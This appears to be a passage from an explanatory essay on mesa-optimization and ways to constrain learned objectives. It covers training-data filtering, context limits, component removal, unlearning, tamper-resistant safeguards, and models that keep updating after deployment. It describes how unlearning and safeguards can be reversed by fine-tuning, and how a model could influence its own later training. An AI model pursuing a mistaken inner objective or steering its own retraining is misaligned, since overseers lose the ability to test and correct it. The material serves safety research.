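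Cannell's forecast has not come true so far, though several years of the decade remain. The research designs that go furthest, such as Hope, adjust many of their own weights while running, but people still choose the architecture and the form of the update rule. The automation has come from outside the network. Willison (2026), a software blogger, defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to train their successors, and describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. This is closer to an older idea, which Cannell attributed to Yudkowsky, of an AI that reads papers and rewrites its own code. Cannell had thought the reading and discussing were unnecessary.

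Only part of Pope's argument has held up better. The logit lens often misreads early layers, and the tuned lens has to learn a separate translation for each layer, so a network's own readout doesn't work at every layer. Even when layers share a code, people can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the two-layer transformer that stopped learning from its prompt, the second layer could clearly use the first layer's output, but the second layer's induction heads were misleading.

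### Choosing the training data

The most drastic way to avoid a wrong inner objective is to avoid inner optimization. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* recommended this because a mesa-optimizer might create further optimizers, each with a slightly different objective. In 2023 its author noted that avoiding mesa-optimizers no longer seemed a coherent aim and sounded like never building powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a milder approach, training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything.

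If a network is trained only on red doors, nothing in the data favours doors over red things as its objective. Adding a few blue doors would separate the two. But variety also favours search in the toy model and rule-fitting in the regression experiments, so more varied data can specify the objective better while making the network more likely to learn to adapt by itself. I don't think there is a general answer to which effect matters more.

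More data of the same kind may not help at all. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and is the only way to turn it on. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, so the data show that the light is what matters. But a network whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp press the button equally often and get identical scores. Training can favor one over the other only in a situation where they would act differently, such as when the lamp has a second switch.

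A simpler method is to leave material out of the training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models lacked much of that knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing material, over ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. This is probably the strongest result for any of these methods, but it applies to knowledge, and a filter that looks for topics would not catch traits that a model can pick up from another model's unrelated text.

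### Limiting what enters the context

A model that never learned something in training can still learn it from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use the missing information when the prompt included it. Filtering the training data therefore needs a matching limit on what the model can read while it runs, including search results.

Such limits can work very well when the learning depends on one identifiable signal, like the rewards for the slot-machine LSTM or the scores in Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts.

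Limiting what a model gets in its context usually removes the benefit of that input too. A model that isn't given the scores can't use them to improve. Limits on the context also don't change what the weights already contain. In the earlier comparison of two networks, keeping examples of y = 4x out of the prompt would stop the fitting network from learning that rule, but the recalling network would still have its slopes of 2 and 5.

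### Removing or editing a component

If researchers find the part responsible for an unwanted behaviour, they can delete it. This is less reliable than in an ordinary program, because other parts may compensate, as happened in the self-repair experiments, and because several parts may produce the behaviour together. For example, halving the output of the attention heads that Kaneko and Baldwin identified gave only partial control over the models' response to scores. A deletion that seems harmless may also mean that other parts have taken over the behaviour, so researchers need to test the edited model for that behaviour.

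Editing has similar limits. Pope cited an experiment in which researchers found neurons that stored a fact, subtracted the list of numbers representing one word and added the list for another. The model's answers often but not always changed to match.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making a network's objective easy to find by giving it a separate component. Designers could write the search procedure themselves and train that component to predict the reward. Training would then select it for accurate predictions, even where a wrong prediction happened to produce good behaviour. The objective would still be learned, however, so it might be wrong about blue doors if it was trained only on red ones.

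### Removing knowledge

Developers can also train a finished model to stop giving certain answers, which researchers call unlearning. A model that no longer answers may have lost the knowledge, or only the route to it. Suppose a network stores the answers to two questions in the weights 3 and 5, and multiplies both by a shared weight g, which is 1. Setting g to 0 makes both answers 0. So does setting the two stored weights to 0 and leaving g alone. The difference appears when someone retrains the network on the first question only:

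| What the removal set to 0 | First answer after retraining | Second answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The shared weight | 3 | about 5 |
| The two stored weights | 3 | 0 |

With a step size of 0.1, two steps restore the shared weight to 0.99. This also brings back the second answer, although the retraining never included that question.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger used the same idea to test unlearning methods, which try to remove facts from language models. They retrained each model on some of the removed facts, then tested it on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first set. For facts learned in the original training, the models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Most of that knowledge must have survived in the weights, since the retraining data did not contain it. This is also an example of Reading 2, because the weights left after unlearning determined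 what the model learned from a small amount of new data.

Tests of unlearning that consist only of questions can't detect this. Deeb and Roger also found that methods tended to look more robust when the facts to be removed had been added in a separate round of fine-tuning, as they often are in experiments, than when the model had learned them in its original training.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

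Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so developers who publish weights want safeguards that this training won't remove. They can use an outer loop like MAML's to search for weights whose safeguards survive a few gradient steps, instead of weights that learn quickly.

Such weights do exist in small networks. In the a·b·x network, if both weights are 0, each slope is also 0 because it contains the other weight, so gradient descent never changes them, whatever the target. But a small change to the weights removes this protection. If both start at 0.1, with a target of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the output reaches 1.88 after 20 steps. Someone who tested the network only from exactly 0 would have wrongly concluded that it could never learn.

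In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues built a safeguard of this kind for language models. Their inner loop simulated fine-tuning by an attacker trying to remove the safeguard, and their outer loop adjusted the model so that the safeguard survived. They reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this and another defence and found that small changes to the fine-tuning setup could make both look far less durable. An outer loop can overfit to the attacks simulated in training, just as it can to the alphabets used in training.

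Finn and Levine's theorem suggests why a guarantee is hard to give. Starting weights can make a gradient step do almost anything, but the theorem assumes that the designer knows what the step will be. Here someone else chooses the data, the step size and the number of steps. Filtering the training data avoids part of this problem because the model has less to recover, although a determined enough person could still teach it the missing material.

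### Models that keep changing after release

All of these methods assume that the network doesn't change after it is tested. But test-time training layers change their state as they process input, and a developer might also let a deployed model keep updating its weights. In either case, a test describes only the state the model was in during the test.

A single delta-rule layer shows how far this can go. Suppose its state is 2 on the day of the test, so it answers 6 for an input of 3. It then repeatedly reads the pair (1, −2), with a step size of 0.1:

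| Times it has read the pair | State | Answer for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 10 | −0.61 | −1.8 |

The trained weights are the same in every row. If the layer resets to its original state before each new text, testers face much the same problem as with an ordinary prompt, and can at least start every test from the same state as users. If the state carries over, each copy's behavior depends on everything it has read since release, so two copies that passed the same test can later behave differently.

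A model's behaviour in tests may not even show which way it will change, as with Arnold and colleagues' layered and merged networks. Hubinger and colleagues describe a subtler case, a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff that exists and which wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans is destroyed. It cleans well because of this mistake. If it later learns where the dirt goes, it stops cleaning, so an update that corrects its belief makes its behaviour worse.

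Testers could include the updates in their tests by letting copies of the model learn from the kinds of data it will receive after release, including unhelpful data, and testing the copies at intervals. After release, the developer could repeat the tests once the model's state had moved a set distance and keep an earlier tested version to go back to. A model that helps to produce or select its own later training data could influence how it changes, so those tests should use data that it had no part in choosing.

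Freezing the model is the simplest option, but it loses the benefit of the updates. In Hope, for example, freezing the weights that produce the values made predictions worse. A developer could allow updates to some parts and freeze the rest, which would leave less to retest, but the frozen parts would still affect what the others learned.
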